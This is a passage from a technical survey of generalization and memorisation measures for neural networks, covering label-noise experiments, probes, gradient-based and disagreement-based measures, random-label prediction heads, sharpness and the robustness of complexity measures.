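
Other measures count the dimensions a network uses, in either its hidden-layer activity or its weights. The local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which data vary around a point. Points along a curve have dimension 1, even in a space with 512 coordinates. *Local Intrinsic Dimensional Entropy* (Ghosh and Motani, 2023) estimates this number from the 100 nearest neighbours of each sampled output of a hidden layer, then averages the estimates.

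In one study, a four-layer convolutional network was trained on MNIST and a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10, with each label changed with a probability of 0 to 50 percent in steps of 10. Over five runs per noise level, the average dimension of the last hidden layer's activations rose with the noise as test accuracy fell. During training on noisy labels, this dimension usually fell and then rose, while test accuracy rose and then fell. This fits the finding that networks learn shared patterns before they fit wrong labels.

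We learn less from the theorem behind this measure than from the experiment. For very large datasets, the theorem limits the gap to a constant times D/(D + 1), where D is the average dimension. That factor rises only from 0.91 to 0.95 when D doubles from 10 to 20. The theorem also assumes that nearly identical images almost always have the same label, which stops being true when labels are randomized. Ghosh and Motani present the result as a guide to trends.

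Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dimension of machine learning models*, count active weights instead. They start from the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much the network's output probabilities change when the weights change, and scale it so that its eigenvalues average 1. If this matrix is roughly constant near the trained weights, their local effective dimension is

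Σ ln(1 + κλᵢ) / ln κ, with κ = γn / (2π ln n),

where λᵢ are the scaled eigenvalues, n is the number of training images and γ is a constant of at most 1. For n = 60,000 and γ = 1, κ is about 870. An eigenvalue of 1 then adds 1.0 to the sum and an eigenvalue of 0.001 adds only 0.09, so the sum roughly counts the directions that affect the output. The scaling removes the overall size of the matrix. That is an advantage over the Fisher–Rao norm, which goes to zero as a network becomes confident.

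Abbas and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with about 100,000 and 10 million weights respectively. They randomised 20 to 100 percent of the labels in steps of 20 and averaged over ten runs. The effective dimension rose with the generalization error on both datasets. When they made the networks larger, it fell with the error, while the parameter count rose. The label noise experiment didn't include networks trained on clean labels, and some runs may have stopped at the limit of 600 epochs before the loss reached zero. The theorem for the measure covers only a small region around weights fixed before the data are drawn. Trained weights depend on the data, so the case for this measure under label noise rests on the experiments.

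### Where the noise settles

Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, studied which part of a network changes when labels are wrong. To test whether images that are neighbours in one layer, A, are also neighbours in another, B, they find each of 2,000 test images' nearest neighbour in A and record that neighbour's rank by distance in B. The information imbalance is the average rank multiplied by 2/2,000. It is 0.01 if the average rank is 10, and about 1 if the layers are unrelated.

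They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images and networks with four convolutional stages on CIFAR-10, at many widths. In very wide networks, images had nearly the same neighbours in the last hidden layer whether the labels were clean or moderately noisy, but their neighbours in the ten output scores changed. When two networks were trained on the same noisy labels from different starting weights, the neighbours in the output scores differed between them, and the difference grew with the noise. Measuring this difference requires at least two trained networks but no clean labels.

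The unchanged hidden layers seem to conflict with the rising dimension that Ghosh and Motani found, but width may explain the difference. A very wide layer with random weights already preserves most of the structure of the images, so training need not change it much. Umar and colleagues also found that noisy labels made the hidden layer less informative in narrower networks that were still large enough to fit the noise.

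Fully random labels did more damage. In large MNIST networks, the hidden layer learned from random labels was less informative than an untrained one. A classifier trained on true labels also did worse on the learned layer than on the untrained one.

### Correct answers inside networks that memorised

Predictions made from a hidden layer can be much more accurate than the network's own. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that uses only one layer's outputs. They grouped the training images by their corrupted labels and found the main directions in which each group's outputs vary at that layer. The probe assigns a new image to the group whose directions make the smallest angle with the image's output.

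With 80 percent corruption, which made about 72 percent of the labels wrong, a fully connected MNIST network that had fitted its training set classified 34 percent of the clean test images correctly. The probe classified over 80 percent correctly on the later layers. A convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST reached 25 percent accuracy, while the probe reached about 75 percent at its best layer. Across eight combinations of network and dataset and four noise levels, the probe at its best layer beat the network in every case except a ResNet-18 with 20 percent corruption. Other standard probes, such as logistic regression, did about as well.

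One likely reason is that a probe pools many images. Even at 80 percent corruption, the true class is still the most common label in each group, so the group as a whole indicates the right class. The probe is also less able than the network to fit individual images.

Training accounts for only part of the probe's accuracy. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) applied the probe at several points in training and found that its accuracy was already well above chance before training began. In the early layers of a ResNet-18 with high corruption, the probe on untrained weights was more accurate than the network at its best epoch. In most of the other networks, probe and network accuracy rose together early in training, and the probe's accuracy fell less after the peak.

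This also affects how to read their most striking result. After the MNIST network was trained on fully random labels, a probe trained with the true labels scored 95 percent on its last hidden layer, while the network itself was at chance. But such a probe is a new classifier trained on correct labels, and Umar and colleagues found that untrained layers can support a better classifier than layers trained on random labels. The 95 percent is evidence that memorising did not destroy the information in the images, but it doesn't establish that the network learned the digits.

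Ketha and Ramaswamy also designed a linear probe and copied it into the weights of the network's last layer. In many cases this raised the network's test accuracy without further training. The edit changes the generalization error but leaves every earlier layer untouched, so it doesn't change any measure computed only from those layers, including the intrinsic dimension of a hidden layer and Loftus's tail index, which comes from a middle layer. Such measures can reveal that the training labels were noisy, but they cannot determine how badly the network predicts. The tail index can't include the last layer because with ten classes that layer has only ten eigenvalues, too few for a stable estimate.

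## Do training dynamics or predictions reveal memorisation?

When Ketha and Ramaswamy edited a network's last layer, its answers changed, but every measure taken from the earlier layers stayed the same. A measure computed from the network's answers will detect such a change. A measure computed during training can miss it because the edit is made after training, but it may detect when a network starts storing individual labels.

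### Gradients that agree and gradients that conflict

For each training image, SGD computes a gradient, the direction of weight change that raises the image's loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. In the last layer, this step is the last hidden layer's outputs for the image, z, multiplied by the difference between the label and the network's probabilities.

Suppose two dog photographs have the same z, and the network still gives each of ten classes a probability of 10 percent. If both are labelled "dog", they produce the same step. If random labels make one a truck and the other a frog, the cosine similarity between their steps is −0.11 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions), so each step slightly undoes the other. With uniformly random labels, two similar photographs get the same label only one time in ten.

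Forouzesh and Thiran (2021), in *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, built a measure on this. They draw two batches from the training set and compare the loss on the second batch after a step on the first with its loss after a step on the second itself. If the batches share structure, a step on either one helps with both. They prove a PAC-Bayes bound on the difference. Under Gaussian weight noise, the only data-dependent part of that bound is the gradient disparity,

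D = ‖g₁ − g₂‖,

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two batches. In practice they average D over all pairs among five batches, and they first rescale the losses because gradients are much larger early in training.

For AlexNet trained on 12,800 MNIST images with different amounts of label noise, the disparity had a correlation of 0.861 with test error across all noise levels and training steps. It reflected the noise level even early in training. The generalization gap did not, which is to be expected, since wrong labels count as training errors until the network fits them.

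They propose using the disparity for early stopping, ending training once it has risen for five epochs. With half the MNIST labels random, this rule gave a test accuracy of 97.32 percent. Ten-fold cross-validation, which trains ten networks and tests each on a held-out tenth of the data, gave 97.28 percent, so the rule saved computation without improving accuracy. On 1,280 images from CIFAR-100, the rule gave 3.7 percent and cross-validation gave 1.6 percent, but guessing gives 1 percent, so neither method produced a network that had learned much.

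Hölzl and colleagues could not make the stopping rule work in larger experiments. It consistently stopped training too early, and a stricter version that requires five rises in a row never triggered in most cases. For ViT on ImageNet, stopping by disparity gave 67.2 percent accuracy, while using a 10 percent validation set gave 73.0 percent. The three runs stopped by disparity differed by up to 13.7 points.

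The measure has a more basic weakness for comparing fully trained networks. Once a network fits its labels confidently, all its gradients are close to zero, and so is the distance between them, whether the labels are true or random. Forouzesh and Thiran acknowledge that measures comparing gradients become uninformative at this point. They expect this to do little harm when the measure is used for early stopping, because overfitting begins well before the training loss gets close to zero.

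### Alignment with the weights

Gradient-weight alignment avoids this problem by using only directions. For each training image, Hölzl and colleagues take the cosine similarity between the last layer's weights and the step that the image calls for. Their measure, GWA, combines these values:

GWA = average alignment / (excess kurtosis + 1.2).

Excess kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate a distribution. It is 0 for a normal distribution, −1.2 for a uniform one, and positive when a few images have unusually high or low values. If the average alignment is 0.3, GWA is 0.25 for a normal distribution and 0.07 for one with an excess kurtosis of 3.

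With two classes, the alignment of one image reduces to something familiar. The gradient's length and its product with the weights both contain the probability of the wrong class as a factor. That factor cancels, leaving

alignment = margin / (√2 ‖z‖ ‖w‖),

where w is the last layer's weights (ignoring constant terms). This is a normalised margin like those in the fourth section, but for a single layer. It explains why the alignment doesn't vanish along with the loss. It also explains why nearly all the images with negative alignment in a human-relabelled CIFAR-10 were mislabelled, since a wrong label that the network has not yet fitted has a negative margin. But the alignment becomes positive as soon as the network fits an image's label, whether that label is right or wrong.

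On CIFAR-10 with 17 percent wrong human labels, stopping ViT training at the highest GWA gave 75.7 percent test accuracy, compared with 75.2 percent using a 10 percent validation set. The difference is no larger than the spread among the three runs. In a run that overfitted its noisy labels, GWA correlated at 0.97 with validation accuracy but only 0.56 with training accuracy, so it was not just tracking how well the model fit the training set.

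With fully random CIFAR-10 labels, the average alignment started near zero and the kurtosis was high. When the network began to memorise, the average rose quickly, the kurtosis dropped, and GWA jumped, then decayed even though the average alignment stayed high. Test accuracy was at chance throughout, so a single reading near the peak would make a useless network look as if it were learning well, and the rule of stopping at maximum GWA would select that moment. Hölzl and colleagues point out that the sharp rise and decay differ from the smoother curve of ordinary learning, but seeing this requires recording the whole curve.

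The kurtosis correction can also fail late in training, when the alignments sometimes split into two groups. The excess kurtosis of such a distribution can be as low as −2, which would make the denominator negative and reverse the sign of GWA.

### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

Predictions on new images test more directly what a network has learned. In the third section, Nakkiran and Bansal found that two networks trained on separate halves of a dataset agree on about as many new images as they get right. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that this can also hold when the networks share a training set. One trains the same architecture twice, changing only the random seed, and counts how often the two networks disagree on unlabelled images.

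For ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the test error was 33.7 percent and the disagreement between pairs of networks was 30.7 percent when only the starting weights differed. When the training data also differed, the test error was 33.6 percent and the disagreement was 34.8 percent. In principle, the disagreement could have been anywhere from 0 to twice the test error. Across networks with different widths, depths and batch sizes, Kendall's tau between disagreement and test error was generally above 0.85. It was around 0.6 within the group trained with altered images and within the group trained without them.

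Jiang and colleagues prove that the two quantities are equal, on average over training runs, if the networks are calibrated as a group. Suppose one trains many networks and finds a set of images for which 80 percent of them answer "cat" and 20 percent answer "dog". The group is calibrated if 80 percent of these images really are cats. Two randomly chosen networks then disagree with probability

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

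A randomly chosen network is wrong if it answers "dog" for a cat or "cat" for a dog, which also has probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Disagreement and error are equal for any other split of the votes too. If calibration is only approximate, disagreement and test error differ by at most the calibration error.

The equality fails in the extreme for a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier. Training it twice on the same images gives the same classifier, so the disagreement is zero no matter how many labels are wrong. The group's votes are unanimous but often mistaken, so the group is badly calibrated. The equality fails less severely for neural networks trained on the same data, whose disagreement is about 3 points below the test error in the example above.

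Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when a warning would be most useful. Checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels, which one could use to measure the test error directly. Jiang and colleagues accept that the method needs calibration to be known in advance, but they think one can usually assume it when the new images come from the same source as the training images.

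When the training labels are corrupted, the estimate applies to the error on corrupted test labels, not clean ones, as the third section explained for agreement.

### Twenty networks with the same random labels

Attri and Guth tested how networks that memorised the same labels behave on new inputs. They trained 20 convolutional networks from different starting weights on CIFAR-10 with true labels, 20 with random labels and 20 with random pixels. They compared the predictions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the group's average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is zero if all the networks make the same prediction, whether confident or unsure. Its maximum is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, reached when each network is certain but their answers are spread evenly over the ten classes.

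With true labels, the divergence between networks stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks diverged for a while as they memorised and then agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, they became more confident while disagreeing more strongly. The contrast was largest after training on random pixels.

Networks trained on the same random labels did not agree on new images, as they would have if they memorised the way a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier does with a fixed notion of similarity. In further runs with different starting weights, the predicted labels for a test image were spread evenly over the ten classes. Two such networks would disagree on 90 percent of images, which is also their error rate, so the disagreement estimate should hold for fully random labels.

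This helps explain why the entropy of a network's outputs did so badly in the 2022 comparison of ten measures. A network that has memorised its labels can be very confident on new images, and showing that this confidence is arbitrary requires training a second network.

### One step on random labels

Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, found a way to track memorisation with one network. They took a GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, with 95.4 percent test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and trained it further on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". It took 99 steps to fit the wrong label. Another GoogLeNet, trained with 50 percent label noise and 58.4 percent accurate, took 2 steps. The more accurate network usually learned new images faster when they were correctly labelled.

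Their measure, susceptibility, replaces the many steps with one. After each epoch, one copies the network, trains the copy for a single step on a batch of images with random labels, records how much the loss on that batch falls, and discards the copy so that the test doesn't affect training. Susceptibility is the average of these drops over the training run so far. For a two-layer network, they also prove that after a given number of steps on random labels, the remaining loss is lower if the original training labels were noisier.

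Among convolutional networks of many architectures trained on CIFAR-10 with 50 percent label noise, susceptibility had a correlation of 0.884 with the share of wrong training labels each network had fitted. Computing that share requires the true labels, but susceptibility can be computed from unlabelled images or from training images with their labels removed.

Low susceptibility alone doesn't identify a good network, because a network that has barely learned anything may also change little in a single step. Forouzesh and colleagues therefore select networks with both low susceptibility and high training accuracy. These networks had an average test accuracy of 76.2 percent, compared with 77.9 percent for networks chosen using the true labels.

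The measure also requires access to the whole training run, and its value depends on the learning rate. To a first approximation, one SGD step lowers the loss on its batch by the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient, so doubling the learning rate roughly doubles the drop for the same network. Forouzesh and colleagues report that their results hold across hyperparameters, but comparing networks trained with very different learning rates would still need some care.

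### Wrong labels in the predictions

The third section introduced the memorisation measure of Baygorrea and Gomes, which resembles the label-noise information of the sixth section but uses predictions instead of weights. Write Y for the true class, Ỹ for the assigned label and Ŷ for the predicted label. Their memorisation term is

I(Ŷ; Ỹ | Y),

the information that the prediction carries about the assigned label for someone who already knows the true class. Dividing it by H(Ỹ | Y), the uncertainty about the assigned label given the true class, gives a number from 0 to 1. Unlike the information in the weights, one can calculate it exactly from a table of predictions and labels. In MNIST runs under the wrong-class rule, it reached 0.86 to 0.94 on the training images after 200 epochs. On test images with freshly drawn noisy labels it was at most about 0.03.

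Counting how many wrong labels a network reproduces is simpler, but some matches happen by chance. With 40 percent pair-flip noise, the network began by classifying some images of each digit as the next digit, whether or not they were mislabelled. After one epoch it matched 21 percent of the wrong labels, while the normalised memorisation term was only 0.003. Subtracting the matches expected by chance removes most of this difference. The memorisation term was also close to the minimum implied by the network's accuracy on clean and mislabelled training images, so it adds little information beyond those two accuracies. It can be used to study memorisation, but it isn't a generalization measure because it requires the true labels.

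The study also tested statistical complexity, which needs no true labels. The statistical complexity of a prediction is its entropy multiplied by its squared distance from the uniform distribution, both scaled to between 0 and 1. It is zero if the network is certain or if it gives all classes the same probability. With ten classes, it peaks at 0.25, when the top class has a probability of about 76 percent and the others share the rest equally. Baygorrea and Gomes average it over the training images.

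Before the main experiment of 89 MNIST runs, they wrote down ten hypotheses with criteria for passing. Five passed, one of which only checked the code. These four failed:

| Hypothesis | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two measures of how much predictions vary both peak while the network is memorising | In at least 80% of runs for each | 100% and 55% |
| Complexity detects mislabelled images about as well as the best existing score | AUROC at most 0.02 lower | 0.318 lower |
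| The time of the complexity peak survives a rescaling of the network's scores | Tau of at least 0.8 | 0.46 and 0.75 |
| Runs with different seeds follow similar paths | Variation below half the smallest distance between corruption levels | 2.3 times that distance |

AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random mislabelled image above a random correctly labelled one. The comparison in the second row is somewhat unfair, because the best existing score uses the assigned labels and complexity doesn't. But simpler scores that don't use labels, such as how much an image's predicted probabilities vary between epochs, also did better than complexity.

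The tenth hypothesis was that complexity would stop separating noisy from clean runs once networks fitted all their labels. The main experiment could not test this because its noisy runs, which used Adam, never fitted all their labels. In the later SGD runs, complexity still separated noisy from clean runs perfectly, but the noisy runs had also trained for much longer.

Complexity worked as a signal to stop training only at lower noise. The table shows the loss in clean test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with stopping at the best epoch.

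| Stopping rule | 0% wrong | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 200 epochs | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Peak of average complexity | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| Best accuracy on 1,000 held-out images with noisy labels | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Label Wave | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

With up to 40 percent wrong labels, complexity peaked around epoch 4 to 6, before the network had begun to memorise. With 60 and 80 percent, it peaked at about epochs 20 and 32, well into memorisation and long after test accuracy had peaked. The complexity peak tends to occur when the network's average confidence reaches about 60 percent. With very noisy labels, confidence rises slowly, and most of the rise comes from fitting wrong labels. Under pair-flip noise, complexity peaked in the first two epochs, and stopping there lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 points.

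Label Wave is an older rule that also needs neither clean labels nor held-out data. It counts how many training images change predicted class from one epoch to the next and stops training when that count reaches its first minimum. Its success on MNIST may not carry over to other settings, since it failed to detect overfitting in Hölzl and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 with human label noise.

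### A second output for random labels

Random-label prediction heads measure memorisation while the network trains on its ordinary task. Each training image gets a second, random label that stays fixed, and an extra output layer, the head, learns to predict it from the network's last hidden layer. The head's loss updates only the head's weights, so the rest of the network trains as usual. If the head predicts these labels accurately, the hidden layer must contain enough detail about individual images to tell them apart.

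*Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (Becker and Risse, 2024) uses ten random labels and a separate head for each true class. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, the heads kept improving after the network had fitted almost all of its true labels, and eventually reached nearly 100 percent accuracy. Becker and Risse then added a penalty that pushed the hidden layers to make the heads' predictions uniform. This reduced memorisation but did not improve test accuracy, contrary to what they expected from classical theory.

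Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, used a single head with 10,000 random labels for CIFAR-100 and 100,000 for ImageNet. On ImageNet, the head on a ViT learned about 70 percent of the random labels without a penalty. Suppressing this learning lowered training accuracy and raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5 percent. The gain disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the random labels every epoch to prevent the head from learning them.

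In the two papers, suppression lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100 for both a Wide ResNet and a ViT. Becker and colleagues suggest that the results differ between the datasets because of how well the training images cover each class. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500. If a class contains a rare kind of image, the model may be able to recognise new ones only by memorising the one or two examples in the training set.

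Several experiments support this. On subsets of ImageNet, suppression helped only when the subset was a large part of the whole. On a version of ImageNet in which some classes had few images, a network with suppression failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. Another part of the explanation is that CIFAR-100's test set contains near-copies of training images, which reward memorisation. Suppression did less harm after new images replaced these copies.

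Wrong labels are a clearer case, because memorising them doesn't help with new images. With 10 percent of the ImageNet labels randomised, suppression reduced the fit to the wrong labels, kept the fit to the correct ones high, and improved test accuracy.

Becker and Risse had warned that a network might move its memorisation to earlier layers, where a head at the end can't detect it. The 2026 experiments confirmed this. When the penalty acted on the last of ViT's twelve layers, heads attached to layers 2 to 6 became more accurate. Penalising all twelve layers suppressed memorisation throughout the network but also eliminated the gain in test accuracy.

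The accuracy of such a head depends on more than label noise. It was higher on smaller subsets of ImageNet, where one would expect worse generalization, but it also rose with the width of a Wide ResNet, reaching 100 percent. In the MNIST experiments of Neyshabur and colleagues, wider networks generalized better, so a measure that rises with width would rank them in the wrong order.

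## Does a measure that tracks label noise also predict generalization on clean data?

A measure can respond to memorisation, like the random-label heads of the last section, and still rank networks trained on correct labels in the wrong order. For example, Loftus's tail index tracked label noise closely but predicted little when the labels were clean.

### Why the two can come apart

Corrupting labels changes the data and can shift test error by tens of percentage points. Changing the width, optimizer or learning rate on clean data often shifts it by only a few points, and affects the weights for reasons unrelated to the labels.

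The share of wrong labels in the training set is an extreme case. It perfectly ranks the networks in any label sweep, but it is zero for every network trained on clean labels, regardless of test error. Label-noise information, discussed in the sixth section, has the same problem for networks that fit all their labels.

Scoring networks trained on clean and corrupted labels together hides whether a measure predicts generalization among the clean-label networks. Suppose ten networks trained on clean labels have generalization gaps of 5 to 10 points, and ten trained on corrupted labels have gaps of 40 to 50. A measure that separates the two groups but orders the networks within each group at random will order all 100 mixed pairs correctly and about half of the other 90. Its tau is then about (145 − 45)/190, or 0.53, which looks respectable even though the measure can't rank the clean-label networks.

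Jiang and colleagues describe the difficulty in causal terms. A training setting may change the measure, which in turn changes the generalization gap, or it may change both without either affecting the other. Varying the label corruption rate creates the same ambiguity, because the rate can affect both the measure and the test error.

### One hyperparameter at a time

Jiang and colleagues wanted a score that would not reward such coincidences. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer) and trained all 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10. Five repetitions and a further run on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, brought the total number of networks above 10,000. They trained every network on the original labels.

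To score a measure on dropout, they computed tau within each group of three networks that differed only in dropout, then averaged over all 729 groups. They did the same for the other six hyperparameters and averaged the seven scores. A measure that captures depth perfectly but is otherwise random gets an ordinary tau of 0.362, but only 0.11 on this average.

| Measure | Ordinary tau | Average over the seven hyperparameters |
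|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.078 | 0.154 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The last row is an artificial reference, computed as the true generalization gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. Even this reference ranks only about three quarters of the pairs correctly when one hyperparameter changes. The clean test is much harder than a label sweep with test errors 22 points apart, where the same reference would almost never misrank a pair.

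The spectral-norm bound did worst, although it resembles the bound that Bartlett and colleagues used in 2017 to separate true from random labels. Its tau was negative for every hyperparameter and reached −0.908 for depth, probably because each extra layer multiplies the bound by another norm, while the deeper networks in this collection had smaller generalization gaps. Other norms also did poorly when dropout varied. More dropout usually reduced the gap but increased the distance from initialisation.

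Sharpness did better, and its magnitude-aware version beat the noisy reference on the average score. That version measures how far one can move the weights, in proportion to their size, before the training error reaches 10 percent. Jiang and colleagues concluded that sharpness and PAC-Bayes measures were the most promising.

They also ran a stricter test, in which they held up to two hyperparameters fixed and calculated how much information the order of the measure's values still gave about the order of the gaps. They scored this from 0 to 1 and kept the lowest result. Magnitude-aware sharpness scored 0.054, which is small, but the true gap with 5 points of noise added scored only 0.050.

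### The worst case instead of the average

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because they thought a theory of generalization should be judged by its weakest prediction, and an average can hide a complete failure.

They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as a depth of 3 against a depth of 4, and called each pair an environment. For each setting they trained ten networks with different seeds, which gives 100 comparisons per environment. The sign-error is the weighted share of comparisons in which the measure changes in the wrong direction, with weights chosen to allow for noise. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in any environment. If a measure is always right in 95 environments and always wrong in 5, its average sign-error is 0.05 and its robust sign-error is 1.

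The study covered 24 measures and varied learning rate, width, depth, training-set size and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). For every measure, there was at least one environment in which it was wrong with every seed. This result is less damning than it sounds, because the worst case over so many environments will expose almost any imperfect measure. The breakdown by type of change is more useful:

- **Training-set size:** most measures correctly fell as the data grew. Some built on Frobenius norms rose instead, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
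- **Depth:** many measures failed in most environments. A few PAC-Bayes measures did better in some of them.
- **Learning rate:** norm-based measures did better than the others.
- **Width:** of 4,000 environments, only 328 had differences in error larger than the noise. All the measures had a robust sign-error close to 1 on these.

The width result affects how to interpret other studies. When measurement noise is larger than the difference in generalization between two networks, whether a measure ranks them correctly is a matter of luck. Jiang and colleagues did not filter out such pairs.

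The two studies disagree in places. For depth on CIFAR-10, no measure in the later study did much better than chance on average, while several did well in the earlier one. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that most of the earlier networks used dropout and theirs did not. Both studies found good average results for the path norm and for PAC-Bayes measures of flatness, and poor ones for spectral norms. Neither study trained on corrupted labels, so comparing their findings with random-label results requires other papers. In that comparison, the ability of spectral norms to separate true from random labels did not predict how well they would do on clean data.

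### Sharpness in larger networks

The success of sharpness in 2019 came from fairly small convolutional networks. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested it on larger ones. They used adaptive sharpness, which limits the change to each weight in proportion to the weight's own size:

max over ε with |εᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| of L(w + ε) − L(w).

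At ρ = 0.002, a weight of 0.5 can change by at most 0.001. Multiplying the weights of one ReLU layer by ten and dividing those of the next by ten leaves the measure unchanged, so Dinh's objection from the fifth section does not apply.

Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, whose test errors ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 percent, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Sharpness also did not identify the best of 72 versions of CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and their captions. Most of these versions were trained further on ImageNet, and the less sharp ones did worse on sketches and other unusual images. For 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on tasks where the test errors differed widely.

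One study trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with a training error of at most 1 percent. Sharpness correlated well with test error among ResNets trained with the same image alterations. Across groups with different alterations, the correlations were weak or negative, at 0.30 and −0.36. For the transformers, one version of the sharpness measure had a correlation as low as −0.68.

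Sharpness mostly followed the learning rate, with higher rates giving flatter solutions. Sharpness therefore helps predict test error when a high learning rate improves the network, as it can for a ResNet trained from scratch. In fine-tuning, a high rate can destroy useful pre-trained features, so the flatter network can have higher test error.

Sharpness describes the shape of a loss surface, which changes when the labels change, so Andriushchenko and colleagues left out corrupted labels and compared only networks on the same surface. They considered this an easier test than the earlier ones, but sharpness still failed it. The 0.911 correlation that Tsuzuku and colleagues found across label-noise levels is therefore no evidence that sharpness can be used to choose between two networks trained on the same data.

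No single definition of sharpness works everywhere, as a small example shows. In a linear predictor whose coefficients βᵢ are products of two weights, a suitably scaled average-case sharpness is proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ|, and the worst-case version to the largest |βᵢ|. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) have a sum of 1 and a largest value of 1, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have a sum of 2 and a largest value of 0.5. The first set is therefore flatter by the average-case measure, and the second by the worst-case measure. The sum is the better guide to generalization when only a few inputs matter, and the largest value is better when many matter about equally.

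### How much a measure varies between equally good networks

A measure that varies with the learning rate may take very different values for networks that predict equally well. Zhang and Louis quantified this with the conditional measure spread, which is the median of |ln C₁ − ln C₂| over all pairs of networks whose test errors differ by at most a set tolerance, such as 1 percentage point. Here C₁ and C₂ are the measure's values for the two networks. A spread of 0.69 means the values typically differ by a factor of about 2.

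Some of that variation comes from the random seed alone. Excess spread adjusts for this by subtracting the median for pairs that differ only in seed from the median for pairs with different training settings, and setting negative results to zero.

Suppose four networks have nearly equal test errors. A measure takes values of 10 and 11 on two seeds with one learning rate, and 30 and 33 on two seeds with another. The natural logs of these values differ by 0.10 between seeds with the same learning rate. For the four pairs with different learning rates, the differences are 1.00, 1.10, 1.10 and 1.19, with a median of 1.10. The spread, the median over all six pairs, is 1.05, a factor of about 2.9. The excess spread is 1.10 − 0.10 = 1.00, so nearly all the variation comes from the learning rate.

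Zhang and Louis applied the scores to three architectures on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with seven learning rates, two optimizers, two stopping rules and eight seeds. These are the medians over the six combinations, at a tolerance of 1 point:

| Measure | Spread | Typical factor | Excess spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate, noise scaled to each weight | 0.08 | 1.09 | 0.09 |
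| Inverse margin | 0.21 | 1.23 | 0.19 |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 0.52 | 1.7 | 0.64 |
| Norm of all the weights | 0.90 | 2.4 | 1.10 |
| Path norm | 1.07 | 2.9 | 1.18 |
| Distance from initialisation (Frobenius) | 1.41 | 4.1 | 1.61 |
| Product of spectral norms | 65 | about 10²⁸ | 74 |

Products of norms are unstable because differences multiply across layers. If two 50-layer networks differ by a factor of 2 in every layer's norm, their products differ by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. In the shallower Network-in-Network architecture, the product of spectral norms typically varied by a factor of only about 40 on CIFAR-10.

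Parameter count scores perfectly and is useless: besides ignoring the labels, it ranked depth almost exactly backwards in the 2019 comparison.

Even in the sweep where the PAC-Bayes surrogate followed label corruption, it rose by a factor of only 1.3, which is less than the factor of 1.7 by which it typically differs between equally good networks. This comparison is rough because the two numbers come from different experiments.

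### Inflating the weights without changing the function

As described in the fourth section, Zhang and Louis proved that the weights of a scale-invariant network, one with normalisation layers throughout, can grow far larger without changing its predictions. This follows from a simple scaling argument.

Suppose run B's weights are twice run A's. Moving B's weights by a given distance turns them through half the angle, so the loss changes half as fast and the gradient is half as large. To make the same change to the function, B needs a step twice as long, so its learning rate has to be four times A's. In general, weights c times as large need a learning rate c² times as large.

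The learning rate in the proof therefore rises exponentially. It grows by a factor of 1/α² at every step, with α slightly below 1, to match weights that grow by an extra factor of 1/α.

Zhang and Louis tried this on MNIST with a fully connected network that had a normalisation step after each hidden layer and a frozen last layer. As they increased the growth factor, test error stayed near 10 percent, but the PAC-Bayes measures and path norms rose by many orders of magnitude. Rescaling the weights to a fixed length before computing the measure could fix this failure, at least when the whole network is scale-invariant.

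### Objections to the audit

Zhang and Louis discuss three objections. The fourth section covered the first, that a measure should react to the optimizer. Their audit separates changes in the function from changes in the weights alone by comparing networks at matched points in training or by using the rescaling above.

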